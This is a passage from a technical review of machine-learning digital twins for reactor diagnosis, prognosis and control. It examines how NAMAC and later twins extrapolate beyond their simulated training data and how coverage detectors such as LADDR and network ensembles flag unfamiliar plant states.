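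*On the Formalization of Development and Assessment Process for Digital Twins* (Lin, Dinh and Bao, 2020) describes the same twins more favourably, reporting relative errors below 5% for both on test data that included points outside the training domain. That is hard to reconcile with the longer paper, unless those points lay only slightly outside. The 2021 paper supports the longer one, reporting that errors grew significantly outside the training domain, especially in prognosis. All three papers agree about the whole system, whose recommendations outside the training domain were, in Lin, Dinh and Bao's words, "either too conservative or could lead to component failure".

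Errors could stay small for pump settings outside the simulated range if those settings led to plant states like those in the training data. Lin compares two tests with settings outside the training range, using networks with a training error of 0.01 (the slides give no units). The test error was 43.03 when the resulting plant states also fell outside the training data, and 0.08 when they fell among the states in the training data.

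### How a diagnosis error reaches the pump

NAMAC uses the diagnosed fuel temperature in several later steps, and Lin and colleagues conclude that errors in the diagnosis strongly affect the choice of action. The largest such error in the demonstration was 13 °C.

The error first affects any action that waits for a trigger temperature. In a real plant, the controller would have to rely on the diagnosed temperature, so it would start the second pump only when the fuel was actually 13 °C above the trigger. Assuming the fuel started at its normal 606 °C, it heated by about 1.7 °C per second on average in the demonstration without any action. At that rate, the pump would start 7.5 seconds late.

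The forecast would also start from a temperature that was 13 °C too low. If the whole error carried over to the forecast peak, it would account for 62% of the 20.9 °C margin. A constant error would not affect the rate of change, because it cancels when one diagnosed temperature is subtracted from another. But if the diagnosed temperature fell a further 0.5 °C behind the true one each second, the prognosis twin would receive both a starting temperature that was too low and a rise that was too slow.

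If every forecast is 13 °C too low, the actions keep the same ranking, and NAMAC still finds the best one. But any action with a forecast margin between 0 and 13 °C wrongly appears safe, and NAMAC may recommend it instead of a SCRAM. If the error varies between actions, the ranking can change as well. The discrepancy checker might miss either problem because it also relies on the diagnosed temperature. If that temperature is too low both when the forecast starts and when the checker compares it with the forecast, the two may agree.

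Lin reports how errors passed between the parts of a later version of NAMAC, tested on its training databases. The prognosis twin's error in fuel temperature was 1.74 °C with exact inputs and 2.41 °C with inputs from the earlier parts. For the final decision, false positives fell from 0.8% to 0.2% while false negatives rose from 0.2% to 1.7%, so the added errors happened to make the system more cautious. Lin comments that errors may not be additive. However, the diagnosis error in this test was only 0.2 °C, so the result may not apply to an error of 13 °C.

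A failed sensor can cause a much larger error. Lin and colleagues disabled one of the three temperature sensors five seconds into a transient and replaced its missing readings with an average of valid ones. When the failed sensor was in the high-pressure plenum, which supplies the core with sodium, the diagnosed fuel temperature began to fluctuate drastically ten seconds later. When either of the other sensors failed, the fluctuations began after 20 seconds.

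The delay is also a problem. In the demonstration, NAMAC made its recommendation ten seconds after the pump failure began. A sensor that failed at five seconds would already have been supplying made-up values by then, but the diagnosis would not have looked strange for another five seconds. The system should be able to detect the missing reading and could then withhold its recommendation. A drifting sensor would leave no missing reading to detect, and Lin and colleagues did not test one.

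### When the plant is the simulator

Lin and colleagues used GOTHIC both to generate the training data and to stand in for the plant, so their tests did not cover differences between the simulator and a real plant. In the demonstration, the recommended action kept the fuel 29.5 °C below the limit. If the real fuel ran 30 °C hotter than GOTHIC calculates for the same pump speeds, the same action would let it exceed the limit.

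The GOTHIC model was also simpler than the reactor. It divided the core into five channels, covered only the main sodium loop and represented the equipment beyond it with fixed conditions. Lin and colleagues compared it with SASSYS, another reactor simulation program, on three transients and found reasonable agreement. The model also imposed the temperature of the sodium in the tank that feeds the pumps, so the temperatures in the two lower plenums may have varied very little. The diagnosis twin may have learned to rely on tiny differences between them, which would help explain why it was so sensitive to the sensor in the high-pressure plenum.

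Real thermocouples could not measure such tiny differences reliably, but Lin and colleagues assumed that measurement error was negligible. Noise would also distort the calculated rate of change. If two diagnosed temperatures one second apart were each wrong by 1 °C in opposite directions, the rate would be wrong by 2 °C per second, more than the average rise of 1.7 °C per second in the demonstration. Averaging over a longer interval would reduce the noise but delay the pump's response.

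Lin and colleagues also simplified the timing. They paused the simulated reactor whenever NAMAC was computing, and assumed that it detected the accident immediately. The pause probably made little difference, since networks this small run almost instantly. Leaving out the time needed to recognise the accident is more serious. An operator would also need time to read the recommendation and decide whether to follow it, and the fuel would have peaked above its limit in less than a minute.

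Records from the real reactor could have tested some of these assumptions. Lin lists two tests in which the operators of EBR-II stopped both main pumps, one in 1984 with the control rods inserted and one in 1986 without a SCRAM. *Loss-of-flow-without-scram tests in Experimental Breeder Reactor-II* describes a series from May 1985, started at reduced power, in which the reactor lowered its own power and kept its temperatures within bounds without any active safety system. Where the paper compares measurements with simulations made beforehand, the two agree well. This suggests that physics-based programs can predict much of the reactor's response to a loss of flow, which is encouraging for training a twin on simulations of it.

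It does not show that GOTHIC correctly links the three sodium temperatures to the peak fuel temperature when one pump is failing and the other is running at 150%. Running the 2020 twins on the records of the two-pump tests would not have settled this either, because the second pump never failed in NAMAC's database. The twins would have been outside their training data, and their own errors would have been mixed with any errors in GOTHIC.

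## 2021 to 2026: attempts to make twins extrapolate

NAMAC's first prognosis twin was trained on a single pump failure, and its predictions for worse failures were too optimistic. Engineers can add a monitor that detects when the plant has left the training data, or build a twin that needs less coverage. Since 2021, several teams have tried to build such twins using wider databases, networks with a memory, groups of networks and physics equations. Some of these twins performed better on more severe versions of a familiar failure. There is much less evidence that any of them can handle a new type of failure.

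### More pump failures and a network with memory

Lin and colleagues rebuilt NAMAC in 2021 with 12,300 GOTHIC transients, divided into three databases of 4,804, 5,000 and 2,496. All of them still simulate a loss of sodium flow, but they now vary in the severity of the pump failure and in the size and timing of the second pump's response. The team specified each failure as a loss of torque, the turning force on the pump, so that the pump's inertia affected how quickly it slowed. Their model of EBR-II included the feedback that lowers the reactor's power as it heats up.

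GOTHIC recorded more than 400 variables for each transient. Lin and colleagues kept the core flow, three sodium temperatures, the pump torques, the power of the core and of the heat exchanger, and the peak temperatures of the fuel and its cladding. They drew the training data from the 5,000-transient database, in which torque ranged from 6% to 150% of normal. The fuel temperature ranged only from 92% to 107% of its normal 605.8 °C, so it never went much above 650 °C, while the limit was still 685 °C. The new database therefore covered many more pump failures but no unsafe fuel temperatures, so the prognosis twin would have to extrapolate to predict that an action would fail.

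The new twins were recurrent networks, which carry information forward from earlier readings. At each time step t, such a network calculates

Sₜ = f(Uxₜ + WSₜ₋₁) and Yₜ = VSₜ

where xₜ is the latest set of readings, Sₜ is an internal state that summarises the readings so far, Yₜ is the output, f is a fixed nonlinear function, and U, V and W are weights set in training. The same snapshot of the plant can therefore give different outputs, depending on how the plant reached it.

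To measure the benefit of memory, Lin and colleagues trained a feedforward and a recurrent diagnosis twin on the same 1,024 transients, all with a malfunction severity of 50%, then tested both on other severities. The errors below are the square roots of their mean squared errors.

| Malfunction | Feedforward twin | Recurrent twin |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, training data | 1.6 °C | 1.4 °C |
| 50%, new transients | 1.6 °C | 1.4 °C |
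| 25% | 4.4 °C | 2.2 °C |
| 75% | 4.8 °C | 1.2 °C |

Adding memory roughly halved the twin's error at 25% and cut it by three quarters at 75%. The recurrent twin was more accurate at 75% than on its own training data, which suggests that this test differed less from the training data than it appears to. The failure was more severe, but the relationship between recent sodium temperatures and fuel temperature probably changed little.

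Memory also made the twin much more sensitive to noise in one sensor. Lin and colleagues added random noise of 0.1%, or about 0.4 °C, to the temperature of the sodium above the core. On the training transients, the recurrent twin's error rose from 1.4 °C to 13.9 °C, while the feedforward twin's rose only from 1.6 °C to 1.8 °C. They explain that a recurrent network depends more on how fast its inputs change, and noise makes successive readings jump. With noise in either of the two temperatures below the core, the recurrent twin was more accurate than the feedforward twin. Training on noisy data would probably reduce the problem, but these results show that a change that helps a twin handle new severities can also make it less able to handle the noise in real instruments.

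Training on a wider database also helped. When Lin and colleagues trained the recurrent diagnosis twin on samples from the 5,000-transient database, the twin's error was 0.14 °C on that database and about 0.35 °C on the other two. These tests had no sensor noise.

### Forecasts that depend on the failing pump's future

The new prognosis twin forecasts the whole transient one step at a time, using each prediction as an input to the next. It needs a few seconds of history to start from. Its error across the 5,000 transients was 47 °C with no history and 3.1 °C with five seconds, and 20 seconds gave no further improvement.

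The final version had an error of 1.70 °C on the database that supplied its training data, and 2.62 °C and 4.43 °C on the other two. When Lin and colleagues let an automatic search choose the network's size and training settings, the first error fell to 1.18 °C but the others rose to 3.08 °C and 6.95 °C, because the chosen settings suited the training database too closely. A developer who compares twins only on new samples from the training database could easily pick the one that extrapolates worse.

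The forecasts also relied on information that a real controller would not have. To predict the fuel temperature, the prognosis twin needs the future torque of both pumps, including how far the failing pump's torque will drop and when it will stop dropping. The diagnosis twin is supposed to supply these values, but Lin and colleagues assumed them for the demonstration. Memory cannot replace these values, because a mild failure and a severe one can have the same history until the milder one levels off.

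Lin and colleagues tested the complete system on 46 pump failures of different speeds and severities. The errors grew sharply when the pump lost all its torque and when the torque fell by more than 5% per second. In three tests with a total loss at 10% per second, a forecast error exceeded 10% of the normal value. Lin and colleagues attribute the large errors to the plant's strongly nonlinear behaviour when the two pumps' torques are far apart. Sodium can then flow backwards through the weaker pump, which does not happen in mild failures.

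By their count, the forecasts met the accuracy requirements in 96% of cases on average, but the scores used to rank the actions did so in only 67%. Points are assigned according to the bands in which fuel temperature, reactor power and pump torque fall. A fuel temperature just below 615 °C, for example, earns five points and one just above it earns one, so a forecast error of a single degree can distort the ranking. The broader scoring clearly helped in the main demonstration, where NAMAC recommended raising the second pump's torque by about 12%, whereas the 2020 version had chosen the highest speed available.

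### Eighteen twins and two measurable quantities

Several twins trained differently will make different errors, so combining them can help if the better ones count for more. It is difficult to tell which diagnosis twins are better, because nobody can directly check their estimates of the fuel temperature. In *Advanced Transient Diagnostic with Ensemble Digital Twin Modeling*, Chen, Lin and Dinh (2022) therefore had each of 18 twins also predict two measured quantities, the temperature of the sodium above the core and the total core flow. Their method gives more weight to the fuel temperature estimates from twins that predict these two quantities well.

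For each twin k, the method combines the present error in the measured quantities, the error accumulated since the transient began and the error in their rates of change:

eₖ = 10 × (present error) + 0.5 × (accumulated error) + 0.8 × (error in rate of change)

After normalising these errors, it gives each twin a weight of −log|eₖ|. If two twins had normalised errors of 0.01 and 0.5, their weights would be 4.6 and 0.69. Scaled to add up to one, these weights would give the first twin 87% of the influence and the second 13%.

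In the training data, the failing pump's final speed was between 51.6% and 100% of normal. For new transients in the same range, the ensemble's error was 1.6 °C, compared with 2.0 °C for a typical single twin. For more severe failures, with final speeds between 0% and 38.7%, the ensemble's error was 2.5 °C and the single twin's was 2.9 °C. The ensemble was more accurate in both tests, but its error grew by a slightly larger proportion outside the training range, so combining twins did not make the error less dependent on the training data's coverage.

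An ensemble is easier to extend, though. When Chen and colleagues included twins trained on a small sample of the severe failures in the ensemble, its error on those failures fell to 2.2 °C. A single twin given a similar sample had an error of 2.8 °C. An engineer can also add a twin for a new scenario without retraining the others and risking their accuracy on the scenarios they already cover.

Chen and colleagues state that their weighting works only if the twins approximately represent the current transient. If a fuel channel were blocked, for example, every twin might predict both measured quantities correctly and still underestimate the fuel temperature. All 18 twins learned from GOTHIC, so an error in how GOTHIC relates flow to fuel temperature would affect them all. In another test, a second control action during a transient changed how the plant behaved. The combined estimate remained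 acceptable, but the method did not flag the change because averaging hid the growing errors of individual twins. Later work used disagreement between twins as a warning signal.

### Adding an energy balance to the training

A physics-guided network has to fit known equations as well as data. Gurgen and Dinh applied the idea to reactor prognosis in 2022. The argument for it is strong, because energy is conserved even in accidents that nobody has simulated. An engineer can also check whether a prediction conserves energy without knowing the right answer, so the equation can guide the network where there is no training data.

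Two equations can describe the heat in a simplified reactor core, one for the solid fuel and one for the coolant:

Cₛ dTₛ/dt = P − hA(Tₛ − T_c)

C_c dT_c/dt = hA(Tₛ − T_c) − ṁc(T_out − T_in)

Here Tₛ and T_c are the average temperatures of the fuel and the coolant, Cₛ and C_c are their heat capacities, and P is the reactor power. The term hA(Tₛ − T_c) is the heat passing from fuel to coolant, where A is the surface area and h measures how easily heat crosses it. The last term is the heat that the flowing coolant carries away, where ṁ is its mass flow, c its specific heat, and T_in and T_out its inlet and outlet temperatures. SAM solves a more detailed pair of equations with the same structure for a bed of fuel pebbles. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (Lim, Pylorof and colleagues, 2025) gives them in full.

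Adding the two equations cancels the heat that passes between fuel and coolant. The imbalance in a network's predictions is then

r = Cₛ dTₛ/dt + C_c dT_c/dt − P + ṁc(T_out − T_in)

which is zero if the predictions conserve energy. Training minimises

L = (1/N) Σ (ŷ − y)² + λ(1/M) Σ r²

The first sum compares the predictions ŷ with the stored values y at N points in the database. The second penalises the imbalance at M points that the engineer can choose freely, including plant states that nobody has simulated. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

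In the coolant-flow example at the start, a model trained on flows above 60% predicted a temperature rise of 250 °C at 30% flow and full power, when the true rise was 333 °C. At a rise of 250 °C, the coolant would carry away only 75% of the heat the reactor produces. Training with penalty points at 30% flow would push the prediction towards 333 °C without any simulations at that flow. This would remove most of the 83 °C error if the network could fit both the data and the heat balance well.

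The same penalty only weakly constrains the fuel temperature. In a steady state, temperatures are constant and Tₛ disappears from r, so a network could predict fuel at 600 °C or 700 °C and satisfy the balance equally well. During a transient, the penalty limits how fast the fuel temperature can change but does not determine its value.

To fix the level, the engineer has to penalise violations of the two equations separately, which requires a value for h. Conservation of energy holds in any plant, but h comes from formulas fitted to experiments, and the engineer will usually take it from the system code. In a steady state, the fuel is hotter than the coolant by P/(hA). If the code uses an h that is 10% too high and calculates a difference of 100 °C, the real difference is 110 °C. A twin that satisfied the equation with this h would underestimate the fuel temperature by 10 °C. The training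 data would contain the same error, so comparing them with the constraint would not reveal it.

Even a conservation law can make a twin's predictions worse if the equation omits a heat loss or a leak. Almukhametov and colleagues found that the pipes of their test rig lost heat in ways their SAM model did not capture. A heat balance without that loss would push a twin towards outlet temperatures that were too high. Similarly, a constraint that requires equal mass flow into and out of a pipe will push the twin away from the correct answer when the pipe leaks. Physics constraints are most useful when the plant reaches new values but the same equations still apply, and they can do harm when an accident changes the equations.

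### Networks that copy the plant's layout

An engineer can also build physical knowledge into the structure of the network. A graph network represents the plant as a set of nodes, such as sections of pipe, joined by links where fluid or heat passes between them. It updates each node from its own state and its neighbours' states:

new state of i = φ(state of i, Σⱼ ψ(state of i, state of j, link between them))

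The small networks φ and ψ can be the same throughout the plant, so each simulated transient provides many examples of how one section affects the next. In the model, as in the plant, a disturbance has to travel along the pipes, which rules out many false correlations between distant sensors. Liu and colleagues at Argonne trained graph networks of this kind on SAM simulations in 2024, and Almukhametov and colleagues' twin for their three-loop rig is also a graph network.

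This structure should help most when familiar components appear in a new combination. It helps less when a component itself behaves in a new way. If the coolant flows forwards in every simulation, ψ is never trained on reverse flow, and the network must extrapolate in every pipe where the flow reverses.

Neural operators address another limitation of ordinary networks, which take a fixed list of numbers as input. An operator network takes a whole function, such as the way a heat source varies along a wall. Kobayashi and Alam (2024), in *Deep Neural Operator Driven Real Time Inference for Nuclear Systems*, suggest one such design, DeepONet, as a response to data that change after training. One part of DeepONet, the branch, converts the input function into a list of numbers, and another, the trunk, does the same for the location where the user wants an answer. DeepONet then multiplies the two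 lists entry by entry and adds the products to get its prediction, so a trained network can give an answer at any location.

Kobayashi and Alam simulated neutrons spreading through a concrete maze 1,900 times, using 80% of the runs for training and the rest for testing. They report that DeepONet was faster and more accurate than conventional networks. Only the neutron energy and the position of the source varied between runs. Every source had the same bell shape and width, and the test sources came from the same ranges as the training sources. The experiment therefore did not test how DeepONet performs outside the range of its training data.

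The choice of input could also cause errors outside those ranges. Kobayashi and Alam multiply the density of neutrons at each point by their energy, so doubling the number of neutrons gives the same input as doubling their energy, although the neutrons would spread differently through concrete in the two cases. An operator network can be accurate only for the kinds of function in its training data, even though it accepts any function as input.

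### A language model that moves control rods

A learned controller depends on simulation even more than a twin does, because the simulator determines which actions appear to work. In *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model (360 million parameters) to change the power of a simulated pressurised water reactor. The model receives the starting and target power as text and writes six numbers, which give the position, timing and speed for each of two groups of control rods. The KOMODO reactor simulator then carries out the command. They tested each version of the model on 2,000 new power changes.

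| Training scenarios | Final power within 1% of target | Within 5% of target |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.0% of runs | 36.9% of runs |
| 10,000 | 26.2% | 83.9% |
| 100,000 | 92.0% | 97.4% |

A simpler rule with six settings for different sizes of power change came within 5% of the target in 75.8% of runs, so the largest model had learned something useful. Most of the model's failures occurred when it moved both groups of rods at once. It did this in only 75 runs and failed in 52 of them.

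The test runs were of the same type as the training runs, with both rod groups always starting in the same positions and the reactor always working normally. A hundred times as much data covered the same range of conditions more densely. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not yet address abnormal operation or sensor faults. The model also succeeded in more than 94% of runs on a second simulator, but they had first retrained it for that simulator.

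The measure of success was also lenient because it was based only on the final power, so a command that overshot the target on the way would still count as successful. The model gives a single command and receives no readings during the power change, so it could not correct an overshoot. Lee and colleagues put the largest model's worst error at under 2%, which cannot be right, because 2.6% of its runs missed the target by more than 5%. Elsewhere they report that 1% of its errors exceeded about 7%, which fits the other results.

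### A controller trained on a copy of a copy

The NAMAC team had considered reinforcement learning in 2020 and judged their database too small for it. Lim and colleagues addressed the shortage of data with two layers of approximation. They studied a reactor cooled by molten fluoride salt, and used SAM in place of a real plant because no experimental plant of this design exists. They trained a fast surrogate model on SAM runs, then trained a smaller network on the surrogate's output. The smaller network simulates 60 months of operation in about one second of computing time, so a reinforcement-learning controller can be trained on it. The controller plans the reactor's power and pump maintenance a month at a time.

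The smaller network predicts only hourly power, pump wear and how demanding each power change is. It does not predict temperatures, so the controller cannot learn to stay within temperature limits. Lim and colleagues use a separate program, a reference governor, to enforce those limits. It runs each planned power change through the surrogate and reduces the change if the surrogate predicts a violation.

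The surrogate's error in core power stayed below 1% during a simulated year, but it was largest while the power was changing. In one demonstration, the governor reduced a planned power change to keep the salt leaving a heat exchanger below 890 K. Despite its low average error, the surrogate predicted a temperature that was slightly too low, so the governor accepted a reduced change that exceeded the limit when SAM simulated it. Lim and colleagues conclude that the surrogate is unsuitable for operation close to the limits.

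They also update the surrogate with measurements from the simulated plant. Measuring about every four minutes instead of every hour made its predictions of later power changes more accurate, but the corrections added oscillations to its prediction of one earlier change.

None of the tests described so far measured how well a twin predicted an entire type of accident that had been left out of its training data. Lim and colleagues came closest when they simulated a fault in the steam generator that changed the temperature of the returning salt. The original twin measured only core power, which the reactor's control system held at its target during the fault, so the twin could not detect it. Its surrogate was also trained with a constant return temperature, so it could not have predicted the plant's response. Lim and colleagues added a measurement of salt flow and trained a new surrogate on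 data that included such temperature changes.

The new twin detected the fault and adjusted the reactor's power, but the salt still exceeded its temperature limit several times. The first violation came as the fault began, before the governor had any information about it. Lim and colleagues attribute the later violations to the surrogate, which again predicted temperatures that were too low, and to the governor's limits, which they had calculated before retraining. They suggest adding a buffer to the limits, but its size would have to allow for the surrogate's error during a fault, and that error is hard to estimate if nobody has simulated the fault.

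## 2020 to 2024: measuring whether the training data cover the plant

The right answer is not yet known when a learned twin makes a prediction, so a controller needs some other sign of whether the training data cover the plant's present state. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers at North Carolina State University and Idaho National Laboratory tried four measures of this. Two of them, KL divergence and dynamic time warping, compare whole databases or whole transients, and the researchers used them to study test results afterwards. The other two, a distance score called LADDR and the disagreement among several trained networks, apply to each new set of readings, so they can run while the plant operates.

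### Comparing two databases

Lin and colleagues measured how far the data used to test NAMAC's diagnosis twin differed from the data used to train it. They first turned each database into a smooth density by placing a small bump on every data point and averaging the bumps:

P(x) = (1/n) Σ K(x − yᵢ)

where yᵢ is a data point, n is the number of points and K is the shape of the bump. They then calculated the symmetric Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the test density P and the training density Q:

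D = Σ [P log(P/Q) + Q log(Q/P)]

The sum runs over small regions of the space of readings. D is zero if the two databases have the same density everywhere, and it grows as their points concentrate in different regions.

The twin's error tended to increase with D, with a correlation of about 0.4. A straight-line relationship with D therefore accounts for only about 16% of the variation in the error, which is too little for deciding whether to trust a twin. Lin and colleagues nevertheless call the correlation strong, and Wang and colleagues later repeated the description.

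One reason may be that KL divergence depends on proportions. Suppose 90% of the training points are at normal temperatures and 10% at high ones, while the test points are split equally. D is then 0.88 (using natural logarithms), although the training data cover both regions. If the test data instead match the training data except that 1% of the test points are at extreme temperatures, where the training density is one in a million, D is only 0.09, although the twin would probably fail there.

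KL divergence also ignores the order of the readings, and computing it requires many readings to estimate a density. In NAMAC's main demonstration, the fuel temperature peaked less than a minute after the pump began to fail, so collecting enough readings would have used up much of the time available to respond.

### Matching transients that run at different speeds

In *Development and assessment of a reactor system prognosis model* (2022), Gurgen and Dinh used dynamic time warping, which keeps the order of events, to measure how far a new transient was from the training database of a physics-guided twin. Engineers originally developed the method to recognise spoken words, according to *A method for automated regression test in scientific computing libraries* (2023). Two people may say the same word at different speeds, so the method stretches parts of one recording to match the other.

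The calculation starts with the distance d(i, j) between reading i of the new transient and reading j of a stored one. It then fills in a table of accumulated costs:

C(i, j) = d(i, j) + min[C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1), C(i−1, j−1)]

The last entry is the smallest total difference between the two transients over all the ways of matching them from beginning to end. The distance from the database is the smallest of these totals over all the stored transients.

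For example, a stored transient might have fuel temperatures of 606, 606, 620 and 640 °C, and a new one might have 606, 620, 640 and 640 °C. Comparing them reading by reading gives differences of 0, 14, 20 and 0, a total of 34 °C. Time warping gives a distance of zero because the new transient has the same temperatures in the same order but starts to heat up sooner.

Wang and colleagues report that the twin's prediction error increased with the distance to the nearest training transient. An advantage of this distance over KL divergence is that one close match is enough to make it small, however rare that kind of transient is in the database.

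The tolerance for differences in speed is a disadvantage for reactor accidents. If the method compares only temperatures, fuel that heats from 606 to 640 °C in five seconds can match fuel that takes 50 seconds. Yet NAMAC's dangerous errors in 2020 came from pump failures faster than the one in its database. A faster failure would usually also produce different peak temperatures and flows, which would increase the distance. An engineer can also include rates of change in the comparison, or set a warping window, which limits how far the method may stretch either transient.

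Gurgen and Dinh used the method to compare complete transients, so their version cannot give a warning during one. An engineer could compare the start of a new transient with the starts of the stored ones, but different accidents can start in the same way. The method also takes a lot of computation. Matching two transients of 2,000 readings each requires a table of four million entries, so matching a new transient against 1,024 stored ones requires about four billion entries. A narrow warping window or fewer readings per second would reduce the work.

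### Distance from the nearest stored reading

Chen, Bao and Dinh (2023), in *Dynamic Model Agnostic Reliability Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models*, designed a score for use in real time. They call it LADDR, short for "Laplacian distributed decay for reliability". For a new set of readings x′ and the nearest stored set x, the score is

L = exp(−2D), where D = √[Σ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² / βᵢ]

and βᵢ determines how quickly the score falls as reading i moves away from its stored value. L is 1 for an exact match and approaches 0 far from the data. The "don't know" classifiers of the 1990s used a very similar score.

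The designer chooses βᵢ by setting an "extrapolation diameter", the width of the zone around a stored value in which the score stays above 0.2. For example, a diameter of 0.36 around a stored value of 0.5 gives a zone from 0.32 to 0.68. Chen and colleagues accepted a prediction if its score was above 0.5, a limit they call arbitrary. If only one reading differs from the stored set, that reading can move 43% of the way from its stored value to the edge of the zone before the score falls to 0.5.

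They tested LADDR on a diagnosis twin that estimated the peak fuel temperature from the core flow and the temperature of the sodium above the core. They deliberately made the twin inaccurate to give LADDR plenty of wrong predictions to detect. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from the GOTHIC value by more than 10 °C. The pump failures fell into the same two ranges of severity as in the ensemble tests by Chen, Lin and Dinh.

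| Test transients | Wrong predictions that LADDR accepted | Correct predictions that LADDR rejected | Share of accepted predictions that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same range as training | 635 of 4,719 (13%) | 931 of 14,756 (6%) | 4.4% |
| More severe failures | 400 of 3,887 (10%) | 3,783 of 10,648 (36%) | 5.5% |

Chen and colleagues use the last column, which they call "peril", as their measure of safety. Peril partly reflects the quality of the twin, because a more accurate twin would make fewer wrong predictions for LADDR to accept. The first column is a better measure of the detector. By that measure, LADDR missed at least a tenth of the wrong predictions in both tests. For the severe failures, LADDR caught a similar share of the wrong predictions but rejected more than a third of the correct ones.

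LADDR's comparison also included the fuel temperature. No sensor in a real plant measures this, so LADDR would have to use the twin's own estimate. The score then falls if the estimate differs from the stored answer for similar readings, which helps to catch a twin that fits its training data badly, as this one was designed to do. When Chen and colleagues tuned the diameters for different goals, only the one for fuel temperature changed, not those for the two measured quantities. Some of LADDR's success in these tests therefore probably came from catching a bad fit, and a well-trained twin would make fewer errors of that kind.

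The tuned diameters may also be too narrow for real instruments. For the sodium temperature, the diameter was 0.0254 of the scaled range, so a difference of about 0.55% of that range would lower the score to 0.5. If the range were 100 °C, that would be 0.55 °C, less than the ±1 °C error of a typical thermocouple. LADDR could then reject good predictions because of ordinary measurement error.

Chen and colleagues had tested LADDR on only three quantities, and they note that many training sets have ten or more. If all the quantities differ from their stored values by the same fraction of the distance to the edge of the zone, the score falls to 0.5 at 25% with three quantities and at 14% with ten. With ten quantities, the designer would therefore need more stored data or wider diameters. Chen and colleagues also intended LADDR for models without memory. A recurrent twin that uses the last ten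 readings from 12 sensors has 120 inputs to compare.

### Three ways to make networks disagree

Wang and colleagues trained many versions of a diagnosis twin and, rather than using distances, treated a plant state as not covered by the training data if the versions disagreed too much about it. The idea had some earlier support from a flood-modelling study they cite, in which networks gave wider prediction intervals for unseen data. They tested three ways of producing the versions.

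The simplest method is Monte Carlo dropout, which needs only one trained network. It switches off some of the network's units at random for each prediction. Wang and colleagues gave each unit a 10% chance of being switched off and made 10,000 predictions for the same readings. They warn that dropout can considerably underestimate the uncertainty.

Langevin sampling adds random noise to training. At each step, it changes the weights θ by

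Δθ = (ε/2) [∇ log p(θ) + (N/n) Σ ∇ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)] + η

where ε is the step size, n is the number of examples in the current batch, N is the number in the whole training set and η is random noise with variance ε. The terms in the bracket push the weights towards values that are plausible in advance and fit the data. Without the noise, training would settle on one set of weights. With it, the weights keep moving among many sets that fit the data about equally well. Wang and colleagues discarded the first 800,000 steps for their simpler twin and then used 1,000 sets of weights as separate networks.

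A deep ensemble consists of networks trained separately, each with different random starting weights and the data in a different order. Wang and colleagues used ten. In one version of the ensemble, each network also learned to predict the variance v of the noise in its data, by minimising

½ log v + (y − μ)² / 2v

where μ is the predicted temperature and y is the correct one. Predicting a larger v makes the second term smaller but the first term larger, so the network benefits only if its errors really are large. The learned variance represents noise, and Wang and colleagues did not use it to judge coverage.

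For all three methods, they measured coverage by σ, the standard deviation of the predicted temperatures. Its square is the variance given earlier for epistemic uncertainty.

If three networks predict 640, 650 and 660 °C, σ is 8.2 °C. Running ten small networks takes little time, so a controller could calculate σ for every new set of readings.

### Two thresholds and a definition of "uncovered"

The detector classifies a state as uncovered if σ exceeds an uncertainty threshold. To measure how often it was right, Wang and colleagues needed to know which states really were uncovered. They decided against using the pump settings that define each transient, because transients with different settings can behave alike at first. They also rejected range checks on the inputs, because these ignore the physical relationships between readings.

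A state counted as uncovered if the average prediction differed from the GOTHIC value by more than an error threshold. A false positive was an uncovered state that the detector accepted, and a false negative was a covered state that it rejected. The detector needs only the uncertainty threshold during operation, and the error threshold is for evaluating it afterwards.

At first, they set the thresholds for uncertainty (σ) and error at each quantity's 99th percentile over the training points. A threshold at the average would have been too strict, because many ordinary training points lie above it.

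### The simple case

The first trial used a feedforward twin with 24 inputs, consisting of 12 measured quantities and their rates of change. Wang and colleagues trained it on 42 transients in which one pump always failed in the same way and the other sped up to more than 130% of its normal speed. They then evaluated the detector on 13 other transients. The results for dropout were:

| Evaluation transients | Uncovered points that the detector accepted | Covered points that it rejected |
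|---|---|---|
| Six with a weaker response from the second pump | 40 of 2,482 | 94 of 1,520 |
| Four with a response like those in training | 79 of 79 | 5 of 2,589 |
| Three with no response and different pump failures | 6 of 3,815 | 98 of 186 |
| Total | 125 of 6,376 | 197 of 4,295 |

Overall, the detector accepted 2% of the uncovered points. This evidence is fairly clean because both thresholds came from the training data, not the evaluation transients.

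The detector's performance differed between the groups that make up the total. In the transients most like the training data, it missed all 79 uncovered points, but the twin's error at those points was always below 5 °C. The three transients without a response supplied more than half of the uncovered points, and they were so unlike the training data that most detectors would probably have flagged them. The six transients with a weaker response are the most informative because they contained many covered and many uncovered points, and the detector missed 1.6% of the uncovered ones.

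Many of the false negatives were predictions that were accurate only by chance. In the transients without a response, the predicted temperature followed the wrong trend but sometimes came close to the true temperature. The definition counts these points as covered, so the detector is marked wrong for rejecting them. Wang and colleagues say the points should still be considered uncovered, in which case the false negatives somewhat understate the detector's performance.

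Which points count as uncovered also depends on the network. With Langevin sampling, 7,353 of the same 10,671 points were uncovered, and the detector accepted 150 of them. That was 977 more uncovered points than with dropout, because the twin's errors and the error threshold were different. An engineer therefore cannot assess a database's coverage once and apply the result to every twin trained on it.

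The value of σ is useful only in comparison with a threshold, not as an estimate of the likely error in degrees. In the transients most like the training data, σ for dropout was about 13.5 °C, while most errors were below 5 °C. A threshold chosen for one method may be badly wrong for another.

In the transients with a weaker response, σ stayed low at first and increased after the failing pump stopped slowing down. This delay is acceptable for diagnosis, since the early estimates were accurate, but it could be a problem for a forecast because the controller may already have chosen its action by the time σ rises.

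### The harder case

The second trial used a recurrent twin and a newer GOTHIC model. Wang and colleagues trained the twin on 54 transients in which the failing pump kept at least 22.2% of its speed. Most of these transients varied both pumps. They tested the detector on 14 transients in which the failing pump slowed below 22.2%, or slowed to 22.2% while the second pump responded less strongly than in training.

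The ensemble with learned variance eventually gave the best results, after Wang and colleagues had changed both thresholds:

| Thresholds | Good predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Wrong predictions rejected | Good predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the training data | 2,990 | 978 | 7,151 | 459 |
| Error threshold raised to 1.5 °C | 3,968 | 0 | 5,805 | 1,805 |
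| Uncertainty threshold also raised | 5,687 | 3 | 5,802 | 86 |

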